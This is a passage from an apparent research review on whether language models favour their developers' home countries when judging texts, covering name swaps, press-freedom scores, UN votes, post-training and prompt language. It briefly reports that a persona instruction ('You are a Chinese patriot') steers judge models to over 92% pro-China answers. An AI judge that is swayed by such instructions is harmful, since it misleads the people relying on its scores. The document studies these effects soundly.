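Swapping the labels made all four models more likely to reject both accounts. This is hard to interpret as a bias for or against a country, because the swap makes the labels false. A passage that praises American help for Greece is not the Soviet view, so a model may be right to answer "both incorrect". The Taiwan paragraph has a similar problem, since changing the author also changes how plausible the attribution is.

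The researchers also told the models to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes. In the comparison between the United States and China, this changed the share of answers favouring either country by at most 4.8 percentage points, or two answers out of 42. But when told "You are a Chinese patriot", all four models chose the Chinese account at least 92% of the time, compared with 14 to 24% before. An instruction that a company adds to its rating service could therefore easily outweigh any influence of the country where the model was built.

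### When the name is relevant evidence

Some of these score changes might be justified. Loi argues that ignoring the source of a text is not a neutral default. Readers don't need to know who wrote a mathematical proof because they can check each step, but when they can't check a claim, they have good reason to consider who is making it, what that person could know and what that person might risk by saying it.

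This objection does little to defend DeepSeek's 0% on Taiwan. DeepSeek had to say whether it agreed with a position, and whether Taiwan should be recognised does not depend on the nationality of the person arguing for it. If nationality does matter, it could count in the text's favour, because a Chinese citizen who publicly supports Taiwan's independence may be taking a serious risk. Loi notes that people often find a statement more credible when it goes against the speaker's apparent interests, provided it is genuine and the speaker has something real to lose by making it.

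A model could reasonably doubt that a Chinese person wrote the paragraph, but whether its argument is good is a separate question. In Loi's reading, models often let one answer affect the other, and do so inconsistently. In an exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its rating of an argument for Germany's limit on public debt from 0.65 to 0.60 when the named author was Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, because the argument did not fit her party's views. But it raised its rating of an argument for reforming the limit from 0.65 to 0.75 when the named author was Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because such an unexpected position seemed more convincing. Claude gave each set of ratings within a single conversation, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

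The objection is stronger for Chupilkin's policies. A government that backs a system for reporting cyberattacks might gain access to the reports, so its identity is relevant to whether other countries should join. This concern should matter more for cyberattacks than for customs forms. Claude's scores fit that pattern, with a gap between American and Chinese backing of 8 points for the customs platform and about 27 for the cyber platform. GPT-5's gap rose from about 11 to 17. Gemini, however, scored both policies about 49 points lower with Russian backing than with American backing, which is hard to explain by the risks of sharing security data.

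Nobody knows how large a justified penalty would be, but the penalties in the table cannot all be right. For the same policy and the same Chinese backer, DeepSeek gave the backing almost no weight when it answered with only a number, but deducted 13 points when it also had to give a reason. The models also treated American support mainly as reassuring, though a government worried about American surveillance might see it as a risk.

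Relevant knowledge can also look like bias in tests that seem to have an obvious neutral answer. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) takes resolutions that the UN Security Council adopted, tells a model that a permanent member vetoed them and asks which member it was. No permanent member voted against any of them, so the test counts repeatedly choosing one country as bias. But a model could repeatedly choose the same country based on how often each member has used its veto, without any hostility towards that country.

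### Outlet names on news articles

Changing the nationality of a statement's author is like changing the byline on an opinion column, and changing a policy's backer is like changing the government that a reporter quotes. Neither changes the country the story is about, and the origin-by-topic interaction concerns that country. Abboud and colleagues come closer by swapping the attacker and the target in otherwise identical scenarios, but they tested legal analysis rather than news coverage.

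Germani and Spitale measured agreement and Chupilkin measured support for a policy, so neither study measured article quality. A model can give an editorial a low score for agreement and still give it high scores for fluency and completeness. DeepSeek's drop of about 51 points on Taiwan is therefore not an estimate of how much a Chinese byline would lower an article's quality score.

The length of the text may also matter. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four families of models on Chinese headlines and found that framing changed how misleading and how severe the models considered the news. Giving them the body of the article substantially reduced the bias in their severity ratings. A name might similarly influence a model less when it judges a whole article than when it judges a single paragraph.

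Two studies change the name of the outlet on an article. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) made screenshots of six news articles on subjects such as transport and public health, changed only the newspaper's name at the top, and asked models that can read images whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source". For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, changing the name from the National Enquirer to the New York Times raised the probability of "yes" relative to "no" from about 1% to 99.8%.

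The model's ranking of the eight outlets, all British or American, closely matched that of Media Bias/Fact Check, and Liao and Cao consider most of the preference warranted. The model did make errors, such as ranking the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, which the rating service ranks higher. The outlet's name also affected the answer about 1.8 times as much as warning signs in the article, though this is less surprising because the question was about the source. The model was built in China but rated an American newspaper highest, so it did not simply mark down the American press, at least on subjects with little political content.

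For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave twelve American, French and Chinese models pairs of short news stories with nearly the same content and asked which one better met journalistic standards. They labelled the stories with the names of 60 outlets, 20 each from the United States, Europe and China. They then calculated how often each model preferred each outlet and took the standard deviation of these percentages. It would be 0 for a model that ignored the names and about 29 for one that always followed a fixed ranking of outlets.

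| Judge | Developer's country | Comparing outlet names alone | Comparing stories with outlet names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 28.1 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | United States | 28.8 | 14.3 |
| Phi-4 | United States | 28.2 | 13.6 |
| Mistral Nemo | France | 28.1 | 5.7 |

When these models saw only names, they ranked them in an almost fixed order. The names had less influence when the models saw stories, but they still had some, even though the stories' content was nearly the same.

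Khan and colleagues then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, with one article per event from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. Most models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when they could see the names. Swapping the names between articles noticeably changed the choices, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Telling the models to ignore their preconceptions about outlets had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. The instruction to be unbiased also had little effect in Salnikov and colleagues' experiment.

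Changing the named source can also change a model's rating without changing what the model does next. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated the same answer as slightly more reliable when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another source's. When the answer was wrong, they corrected it every time under both labels. A small change in a news score may likewise have no practical effect unless it moves an article across a threshold.

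In Khan and colleagues' study, models with strong preferences tended to rank outlets similarly, which suggests that models from different developers share much of the preference. The researchers chart each model's ranking of the 60 outlets but do not test whether Chinese models prefer Chinese outlets more than American and French models do. That comparison would measure bias towards the home country's press, and the researchers have published the code and data needed to make it. However, the four Chinese models come from only two developers, and one of the four models is DeepSeek's retrained version of Meta's Llama.

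## Scores set against expert ratings, official votes and public surveys

A name swap can show that a label changed a score, but not which score was right. Determining that requires a standard from outside the models, such as the AllSides labels used for American slant. For international subjects, researchers have used expert ratings of countries, United Nations votes and public surveys. The models in these studies rate countries, resolutions and values rather than news articles, so the results are only indirect evidence of how models score news. One of the studies does measure home bias directly.

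### Press freedom in 180 countries

Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, compared six models' scores for press freedom with the 2024 World Press Freedom Index. The campaign group Reporters Without Borders publishes the index annually and bases it mostly on a questionnaire for journalists, researchers and human rights defenders. The researchers asked each model the same 117 questions about each of 180 countries, such as whether broadcast licensing in Cameroon is transparent. Each answer earns between 0 points (worst) and 100 (best), which gives each model a score for each country on the index's scale.

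The study separates three quantities. The first is general underrating: every model scored most countries below the index. The second is underrating that grows with freedom. For each model, the researchers fitted a line,

error = intercept + slope × index score,

where the error is the model's score minus the index score. All six slopes are negative. Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates, has the steepest. Its line puts a country that scores 25 on the index about 4 points too high, and one that scores 75 about 29 points too low.

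The third quantity is home bias, which the researchers estimate with a regression. In it, a score depends on the country, on whether a model or the index produced the score, and on an extra term, γ, that applies when a model scores its developer's country. γ is in effect a difference-in-differences, the model's error on its home country minus its usual error on other countries. A model can therefore have a positive home bias and still score its home country lower than the index does.

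The paper gives two sets of home-bias figures, one in the main text and one in an appendix. The appendix has no figure for Qwen.

| Judge | Home country | Countries underrated | Average error | Slope | Home bias, main text | Home bias, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 71% | −5.6 | −0.18 | 11.49 | 26.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 | United States | 96% | −16.8 | −0.33 | 9.53 | 6.51 |
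| Qwen2.5 32B | China | 93% | −16.0 | −0.36 | 9.2 | – |
| GPT-4 | United States | 97% | −16.8 | −0.19 | 8.06 | 5.47 |
| Mistral Large | France | 87% | −11.9 | −0.32 | 2.29 | −2.91 |
| Falcon 180B | UAE | 89% | −16.6 | −0.67 | 1.9 | 18.02 |

According to the main text, the American models favour their home country about as much as the Chinese models do, and Gemini's figure is slightly higher than Qwen's. If these figures are right, home bias is not limited to models from authoritarian countries.

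### Why the two sets of figures differ

In the appendix, DeepSeek's home bias is four to five times that of the American models, Falcon's rises from the smallest of the six to 18 points, and Mistral's changes sign. The main text reports a weak positive bias for Mistral, significant only at the 10% level, but the paper's chart shows a negative one. The abstract gives the share of countries underrated as 71 to 93%, but the results go up to 97%.

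The slopes may explain much of the disagreement over home bias. Models underrate freer countries more, so every model is relatively lenient towards countries with low index scores, such as China and the UAE. An estimate that subtracts only a model's average error will include this leniency in the home bias of a Chinese or Emirati model and understate the home bias of an American or French one. The main-text figures may adjust for the slope, since they are lower than the appendix figures for DeepSeek and Falcon and higher for Gemini, GPT-4 and Mistral. This is a guess, because the equation printed in the paper has no term for the slope.

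Even then, DeepSeek's main-text figure looks too low. Loaiza and colleagues report that DeepSeek scored China nearly 20 points above the index. For countries that score between 10 and 40, as China does, DeepSeek's line predicts an error of less than 3 points in either direction. Its home bias should therefore be near 20 points, about twice that of the American models.

Each of these figures also depends on a single country. Index scores explain only about 7% of the variation in DeepSeek's errors, so DeepSeek must also misjudge many foreign countries by a wide margin. A count of the foreign countries it overrates by as much as it overrates China would show whether its treatment of China is unusual.

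The result does not depend on the order of the answers. When the researchers shuffled them for 22 countries, home bias was 15 to 18 points for DeepSeek, 9 to 12 for Gemini and 7 to 10 for GPT-4.

### Whether the experts are right

The index is the judgement of one organisation, Reporters Without Borders, and Loaiza and colleagues acknowledge that another benchmark might give different results. If the index rates the United States too harshly, accurate models from any country would seem to favour the United States. In the appendix, the Western models and the Chinese Qwen all favour the United States, while DeepSeek and Falcon show no significant bias. Some of the American models' apparent home bias may therefore come from an error in the index or a bias shared by models from several countries. China is a clearer case, because Gemini and Falcon scored it lower than their general pattern predicts,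 while DeepSeek and Qwen scored it higher.

The researchers suggest that the models underrate freer countries more because a free press reports its own problems, which gives the models more criticism to learn from. Another possible explanation is that the models avoid answers such as "Yes, completely", which would make them score the freest countries too low whatever they had read about them.

*Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (Weidmann, Faulborn and García, 2025) compared two American models' ratings of 171 countries with those from V-Dem, a project that collects country experts' ratings of political systems. The comparison covered 54 indicators, most of which use short scales, such as 0 to 4. GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.28 points lower than the experts' and were too low for about 80% of countries, while Llama 3.1's averaged 0.5 points higher and were too high for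 97%. Two models from the same country can therefore differ from experts in opposite directions. Both models came close to the experts' ratings for countries on which the experts agreed with one another, and differed most where the experts disagreed, mostly in poorer and less democratic countries. Models' judgments of news coverage may likewise differ most from experts' on contested international stories.

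Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the task with newer models. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 0.59 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, so the American and Chinese models did about equally well. They warn that the V-Dem ratings were public before these models were trained, so a model might be reproducing the experts' ratings from its training data instead of producing independent ones. The same problem applies to any published ratings. Recall can't fully explain the press freedom scores, since a model that reproduced the index from its training data would not miss it by 16 points.

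### Votes on United Nations resolutions

A country's votes are on record, so they are a firmer standard of comparison than expert opinion. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four models the full texts of 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted by non-unanimous vote between 1946 and 2025. Chupilkin instructed each model to judge only the substance, without representing any country, and to answer "support", "abstain" or "oppose".

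The simplest way to compare a model with a country is to code these answers as 1, 0 and −1 and calculate

S = 1 − Σ(*y*ₘ − *y*꜀)² / 4*N*,

where *y*ₘ and *y*꜀ are the model's and the country's votes and *N* is the number of resolutions on which both voted. Full agreement gives 1 and constant opposition gives 0. The trouble is that two voters who support nearly everything will look alike whatever their politics.

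Chupilkin therefore also used a method that political scientists developed for countries. It gives each voter a position θ on a line and each resolution a weight β for how sharply it divides the two ends of the line. A voter's leaning on a resolution is βθ plus noise, and two cut-off points turn that leaning into a vote. Resolutions that divide the two ends sharply affect the positions most. The table shows each model's distance from the nearest permanent member of the Security Council and from the United States in 2001–2025. The last column covers the 2,104 resolutions from the whole period that the United States opposed and China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported.

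| Judge | Support, all resolutions | Nearest permanent member | Distance from the US | Support where US opposed, China and Russia supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | Russia (0.25) | 2.41 | 96.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.5% | Russia (0.14) | 2.27 | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | Russia (0.18) | 2.01 | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | France (0.41) | 1.46 | 36.1% |

All four models were farther from the United States than from any other permanent member of the UN Security Council, and the three American models were farther from it than DeepSeek was. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models favored their developers' countries. On the simpler measure, DeepSeek agreed least with China.

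These results do not show that GPT-5 shares Russia's aims. Every text in the sample had already passed a vote, and many endorse broad goals such as ending hunger or poverty. China supported 84.8% of the sample and Mexico 92.6%. In 2024, the Assembly voted by 128 to 50 for a resolution on preventing an arms race in space, which all four models supported and the United States did not. The text calls for peaceful exploration, but it also welcomes a draft treaty from China and Russia, and a government may vote no because of that kind of clause.

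The models differ mostly in how readily they say yes or no overall. DeepSeek's support was only 1.7 percentage points lower on resolutions that set the United States against China and Russia than on the whole set. That is within the range of the American models, whose support dropped by 1.2 points for GPT-5, 5.1 for Gemini and 12.6 for Claude. Each model answered only once per resolution, using a single English prompt, and DeepSeek was again the only Chinese model.

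An earlier test gave a different ranking. Zhang and colleagues told their four models to vote as UN delegates on 5,602 roll calls from 1946 to 2012, then used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with 200 delegations. Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini all disagreed with China more often than chance would predict, GPT-4o mini most of all. Gemini did not, but it was the only model whose votes aligned poorly with those of the United States, which ranked 181st among the delegations in agreement with it. The two studies conflict on how closely OpenAI's models match the United States, perhaps because the model versions, instructions and measures differ. In neither study did a model's country of origin predict which countries' votes it matched.

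### Chinese models and American values

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers the most developers, with ten Chinese and ten American models. The models answered two surveys that people in both countries had already taken: a questionnaire on moral values such as care and loyalty, and 19 items from the World Values Survey on whether actions such as divorce or the death penalty are justifiable.

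The researchers first rescaled every person's and model's answers to the same average and spread, to remove differences in how harshly they scored. They then measured how closely each model's pattern of answers matched each person's.

All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, their similarity to Chinese respondents was 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans, averaged across the Chinese and American model groups. The interaction with developer origin was 0.03, which, given how the researchers coded the groups, implies a gap of about 0.285 for Chinese models and 0.315 for American ones. Chinese origin narrowed the gap, but only by a tenth of its average size. The study found no such interaction on the moral questionnaire.

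Five models refused to answer some World Values items, including the one on abortion, and the researchers left them out of that calculation. If models refuse mainly where their developers are most cautious, leaving them out could hide some of the difference. The moral questionnaire also distinguishes poorly between the two countries, because the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. The models leaned towards the Americans far more strongly than the Chinese average did.

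Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the cause. Chinese developers may use English text and the output of American models, and training a model to be harmless may favour answers that Americans also prefer. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports on a study suggesting that origin has a stronger influence, and that models tend to adopt the views of the companies and countries that build them.

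### Headlines about the Security Council

*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* comes a little closer to news by testing headlines. Four models wrote neutral headlines about draft resolutions that the Security Council had failed to adopt, as well as headlines that deliberately favoured or criticised each permanent member. The researchers used embeddings to measure whether the neutral headlines were more similar to the favourable or the critical ones. A score above 0 means they were closer to the favourable ones.

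All the average scores were within about 0.04 of zero. Every model's headlines leaned slightly against Russia and slightly towards France. There is a hint of home bias, since Qwen had the highest score for China (+0.006), Mistral for France (+0.039) and GPT-4o mini for the United States (+0.019). If origin made no difference, all three would happen together about once in 32 times. But this pattern was picked out after the results were known, and it does not recur when the models act as each country's representative and vote on the same drafts. Compared with the countries' real votes, Llama's simulated votes were the most favourable to both China and France, and Mistral's were the most favourable to the United States. Qwen overstated the United States' support by 22 points in total and China's by only 7.

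In two further tests, the models judged which members were least cooperative or contributed most on given issues. All four, including Qwen, judged China more harshly than the benchmark's baseline does. The baseline scores countries by their votes on failed drafts, adding half a point for a vote in favour and subtracting a full point for a vote against. Under this scoring, China ranks as the most cooperative member on four of the Council's eight functions. Anyone who thinks cooperation involves more than voting could reject the baseline, and with it most of the apparent bias against China.

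### Favouring home without taking its side

DeepSeek overrates China on press freedom, yet it votes more like France and answers value surveys more like an American. These findings are compatible because home bias depends on what is being compared. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between comparing one model's ratings of several countries and comparing several models' ratings of one country. In the study, four models rated world leaders from 1 to 5. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than GPT-4o, Grok or Mistral did, but it still rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi. When it rated places instead of leaders, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. Mistral, from France, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

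Suppose all models would give the United States 70 and China 40 based on the text they share, and each then adds 5 points for its home country. Chinese models would give the United States 70 and China 45, while American models would give them 75 and 40. The difference-in-differences is (70 − 45) − (75 − 40) = −10, which shows a clear home bias on both sides, but every model still scores the United States higher. The values survey found this combination of a large shared preference and a small effect of origin.

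The tasks also differ in whether they mention the home country. Every press freedom question names a country, but a question about divorce names none. The UN prompt included an instruction not to represent anyone. If a developer's influence is strongest when its own country is mentioned, as DeepSeek's reactions to Chinese authors suggest, home bias would appear in the press freedom task and hardly in the others.

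News articles often name countries, as the press freedom questions do. Credibility scores are the most likely to be affected, because a model that overrates China's press freedom might also give a higher credibility score to a Chinese newspaper's account of its own government. None of these studies had the same models score articles as well, so nobody knows whether a 10- or 20-point error about a country's press carries over to the scores for its news stories.

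## Effects of training stage and prompt language

A language model could acquire a national preference during initial training, which produces a base model that only predicts text, or during post-training, which uses example answers and feedback to turn the base model into an assistant. Developers in different countries draw on much of the same web text, but each does its own post-training, so post-training is the more obvious source of differences between their models. A model may also favour China more when prompted in Chinese than in English, wherever its developer is based, which would make the effect of the developer's country harder to isolate.

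### Seven models before and after post-training

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of seven small open models. Three are Western (the French Mistral, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma) and four are Chinese (Alibaba's Qwen, Baichuan, Zhipu's GLM and 01.AI's Yi).

The researchers wrote 79 short scenarios with blanks for two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, B shoots it down, and the two governments disagree about whether the incursion was a mistake. The researchers filled the blanks with 28 pairs of countries and asked models which country had acted more justifiably, then which had acted less justifiably. A model that answers "China" both times is repeating the same answer regardless of the question, which doesn't show that it favors China. The main analysis therefore uses only the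 31 scenarios in which the preferred answer usually changed when the question was reversed.

The models answered with a letter, A or B, and the researchers recorded the probability of each. They report log-odds, the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other:

log-odds = ln(P(China) / P(other country))

The table gives the average scores for the Chinese models in English. A score of zero means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and a negative score means a preference for the other country.

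| Model | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's scores correspond to a 46% chance of siding with China before post-training and a 95% chance afterwards. The odds rose by a factor of e^3.06, or about 21, from slightly below even to about 18 to 1. The paper reports an 18-fold shift, but that figure is the final odds rather than the increase.

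All three Western models became less favourable to China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Bladon and Bent count this as a shift towards the developer's country or region, so by their count six of seven models moved as expected. If each direction were equally likely, at least six of seven would move the same way one time in eight. They also count any move against China as a move towards home, which doesn't fit Mistral well, because its post-trained version scored −1.46 on favouring France in English.

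Comparing the two groups gives somewhat stronger evidence, because post-training might make every model a little less favourable to China. Yi's drop was smaller than any Western model's, so all four Chinese changes rank above all three Western ones. A rank test gives a p-value of 0.057, the lowest possible with seven models.

However, the results for two of the seven models are hard to interpret. Post-trained Mistral gave A and B a combined probability of only 9% in English, and its base model gave them almost none, so Mistral's scores describe answers it would rarely have produced. GLM's base model behaved differently from the other six and may already have learned from assistant-style examples.

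The size of a preference also depended on the prompt. When the models had to give one or two sentences of reasoning before answering, six of seven still leaned the same way, but Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +0.84 and GLM's from −0.10 to −2.47. Telling Qwen to be neutral roughly halved its preference.

The preference persisted with invented country names. Of eight fictional countries, Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong most and the English-sounding Bretherland least, while Mistral favoured Bretherland most. Researchers who mask country names in news articles would need replacements that don't sound like either side's.

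The paper's title is stronger than its evidence supports. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have preferences that a choice between two letters does not reveal. They also cannot tell which part of post-training caused the changes or whether any developer intended them.

### State media in the training data

The usual view is that a model's political slant comes from its training text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six studies published in Nature, provides strong evidence for this view.

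The researchers first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for long overlaps with newspaper stories based on government scripts and with articles from an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They found them in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the material.

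Researchers continued the first stage of training for separate versions of Meta's Llama 2 on scripted news, other state-controlled news about the same topics, or ordinary Chinese web text. Every version then went through the same kind of English-language post-training. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

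Commercial American models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions about other subjects, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. Waight and colleagues also tested models on 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Messing, one of the researchers, notes that these audits date from 2023 and 2024, and that newer models complete phrases from Chinese state media at higher rates.

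The two sets of findings are compatible because both stages of training can matter. Waight and colleagues changed the training text and kept the post-training the same, while Bladon and Bent compared models before and after post-training. The questions also differed. Bladon and Bent used imaginary incidents and left out subjects such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, while Waight and colleagues asked about real leaders and institutions. Text from the first stage could also create associations that affect answers only after post-training. But the Llama 2 results rule out the strong claim in Bladon and Bent's title that the data are not responsible.

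American and Chinese models both train on text from state media, so it would tend to push all judges in the same direction. A gap between developers must therefore come from something they do differently. One candidate is a larger share of Chinese text, but the base Qwen model, which Bladon and Bent describe as trained mainly on Chinese text, was close to neutral. If post-training is the main cause, embedding models, which developers train for search rather than conversation, should differ less by country than chat models do.

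### Chinese rules on political content

Chinese law gives developers a reason to control how their models answer political questions. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "Core Socialist Values". They prohibit, among other things, content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. A provider that discovers illegal content must correct the problem, for example by training the model further, so the law can directly affect post-training. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment.

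Under a technical standard in force since November 2025, a provider must test its model on 2,000 questions, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava institute CEIAS. The model must either refuse or answer within approved limits on at least 90% of them, and may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. In its 2026 translation of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology*, the research centre CSET says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements.

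These rules do not produce a uniform preference. The four Chinese developers in Bladon and Bent's study work under the same law, but only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a more consistent pattern in refusals. Chinese-built models were more likely to refuse a political request about China than an identical one about a foreign or fictional place. Liu and colleagues do not attribute this to the law alone, because Chinese models also differ from others in training data and design. Refusals could also distort news scores, because if a judge model declines to score the most sensitive articles about China, its average for China coverage will be based only on the less sensitive ones.

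### English and Chinese prompts

Guey and colleagues separated the effects of developer origin and language in their study of US–China disputes. They collected 19,712 responses in English and Mandarin from 11 models: five Chinese, five American and one French.

Some models tend to agree with whatever they read, which can look like a political opinion. Guey and colleagues correct for this with balanced keying, a method from survey research. One item states that an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and a second version swaps "preserve" and "undermine". Agreeing with the first counts as +1, towards the United States, and agreeing with the second counts as −1. A model that agrees with both gets an average of 0, while one that agrees with the first and disagrees with the second gets +1. The French model, Mistral Small, showed the strongest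 tendency to agree of the 11 models, but its balanced score was only 0.05 on the scale from −2 to +2.

Topic accounted for 9.2% of the variation in the answers, developer origin for 9.1% and language for 8.8%. All 11 models gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English, by an average of 0.84 points, which is close to the average gap of 0.87 between the Chinese and American models. Switching to Portuguese, which is neither country's main language, shifted the answers by only 0.12 points, so most of the Mandarin shift is not a general effect of switching from English.

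Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, studied what models write in response to ordinary requests such as "Write a letter to my boss about X". The requests covered 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. Each of four models answered 36,000 prompts, half in each language. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each answer as a refusal or as positive, neutral or negative towards the issue, with two grades each for positive and negative. The table shows the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones.

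| Model | US issues, English | China issues, English | US issues, Chinese | China issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +11.6 | −22.2 | +19.0 | +13.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | +3.1 | −27.8 | +8.0 | −10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −5.5 | −18.0 | −13.6 | +23.2 |
| Qwen 3 | −5.8 | −14.3 | −16.1 | +28.2 |

In English, all four models wrote more favourably about the US issues than the China ones, by 32 points for the American models and 11 for the Chinese models. The difference-in-differences is about −22. In Chinese it is −53, because the Chinese models changed much more with the language than the American models did. Guey and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effects of origin and language added together, with almost no interaction.

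A positive answer about an issue does not always favour the country involved. For example, the China issues include "Chinese cyber-espionage", and the US issues include closer cooperation between China and Russia against the United States. The two sets of issues also reflect what each country's press chose to report about the other. By Lim and Röttger's own measure, which compares whole distributions of labels, the average effect was 0.066 for language and 0.056 for origin. Origin mattered relatively more on most US issues, and language on many of the China issues.

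*Do language models favor their home countries?* also compares prompts in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, with prompts in traditional Chinese, the main script in Taiwan and Hong Kong. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the Western models did, and its ratings were highest in simplified Chinese. The difference between scripts could come from the press in each place, or from controls that the developer applied mainly to mainland users' prompts. DeepSeek's written reasoning about Xi repeatedly mentioned the need to avoid sensitive topics, which suggests that such controls played some part.

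Prompting in Mandarin makes some models more favourable to China, but not all. In Bladon and Bent's study, it moved five of the seven post-trained models towards China but reduced Qwen's score from +2.91 to +1.92. CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. On the ten most affected topics, material about China displaced much of the answer in 24% of English cases and 59% of Mandarin ones. For Qwen 3.5, the rate was about 14% in both languages. CEIAS asked each question only once and relied mainly on Claude to score the answers.

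### Sixteen languages

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models from five countries in 16 languages, on 14 topics such as immigration, gender and renewable energy. On each topic in each language, every model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten that were meant to be neutral. A probe trained on the embeddings of the passages for and against then measured where the neutral ones fell between them. A model's "neutral point" depends on the language if, for example, its neutral passages on immigration are closer to its arguments for immigration in Thai than in English.

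Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in this neutral point, topic for 26% and everything to do with the model for 12%. The researchers therefore concluded that language matters about five times as much as the choice of model. Almost none of the language effect was a fixed slant for each language, since the same language could lean one way on democracy and the other way on crime.

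The systematic part is small, though, since about 88% of the variation came from differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language. Replacing one neutral phrase with another, such as "about" with "regarding", moved the neutral point by 0.163 units. Changing the language moved it by 0.284 and changing the model by 0.085. All the models received the same translations, so part of the shared language pattern could come from the translators' choice of words.

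### Why the estimates of origin's weight differ

The two studies' estimates are closer for language than for origin. Language accounts for 8.8% of all the variation in Guey and colleagues' data and about 7.4% in Amayuelas and colleagues' data (62% of the systematic variation, which is 12% of the total). Origin accounts for 9.1% in the first study, while all differences between models together account for only 1.4% in the second. These shares are only roughly comparable, because the second study varied its prompts more.

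The topics are the most likely reason, since China and the United States have no opposing national interests in school funding or public transport. The 16-language study also included only two Chinese models among its 11. Even among US–China disputes, Guey and colleagues found that the gap between American and Chinese models ranged from 0.14 points on the role of the dollar to 1.50 on Taiwan. How much a developer's country appears to matter can therefore depend on the topics a study covers.

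The language effect also depends on the range of languages tested. Guey et al. and Lim and Röttger used the main languages of the two rival countries, so any difference between their presses could appear as a language effect. With 16 languages, the effect includes many differences unrelated to that rivalry.

The measures also differ. A model's choice of answer about Taiwan shows its position directly, while the neutral point compares the model's neutral writing with its own arguments for and against, so it misses any slant that affects all three equally. Rankings of models can also change with the language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave five models a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten pairwise rankings in English reversed in Spanish or French, depending on the language and the scale.

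### Judges that read several languages

These studies mainly measure models' choices and writing, so applying their results to news scores is an inference. The little direct evidence on judging is reassuring. Guey and colleagues had an American and a Chinese model label 1,505 free-text answers about US–China disputes, and their labels matched 97.9% of the time. Lim and Röttger's judge matched human labels about equally well in English (F1 of 0.81) and Chinese (0.80). But neither test used news articles, and it is easier to agree on which side a text takes than on its quality or credibility.

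If language affects news scores as it affects writing, the most serious risk is a sample that covers each country in its own language. In Lim and Röttger's figures, the difference-in-differences for the same models is −22 when all prompts are in English, but −37 when prompts on US issues are in English and those on China issues are in Chinese. A language effect cancels out only when it shifts every judge's scores equally, and here the Chinese models shifted more.

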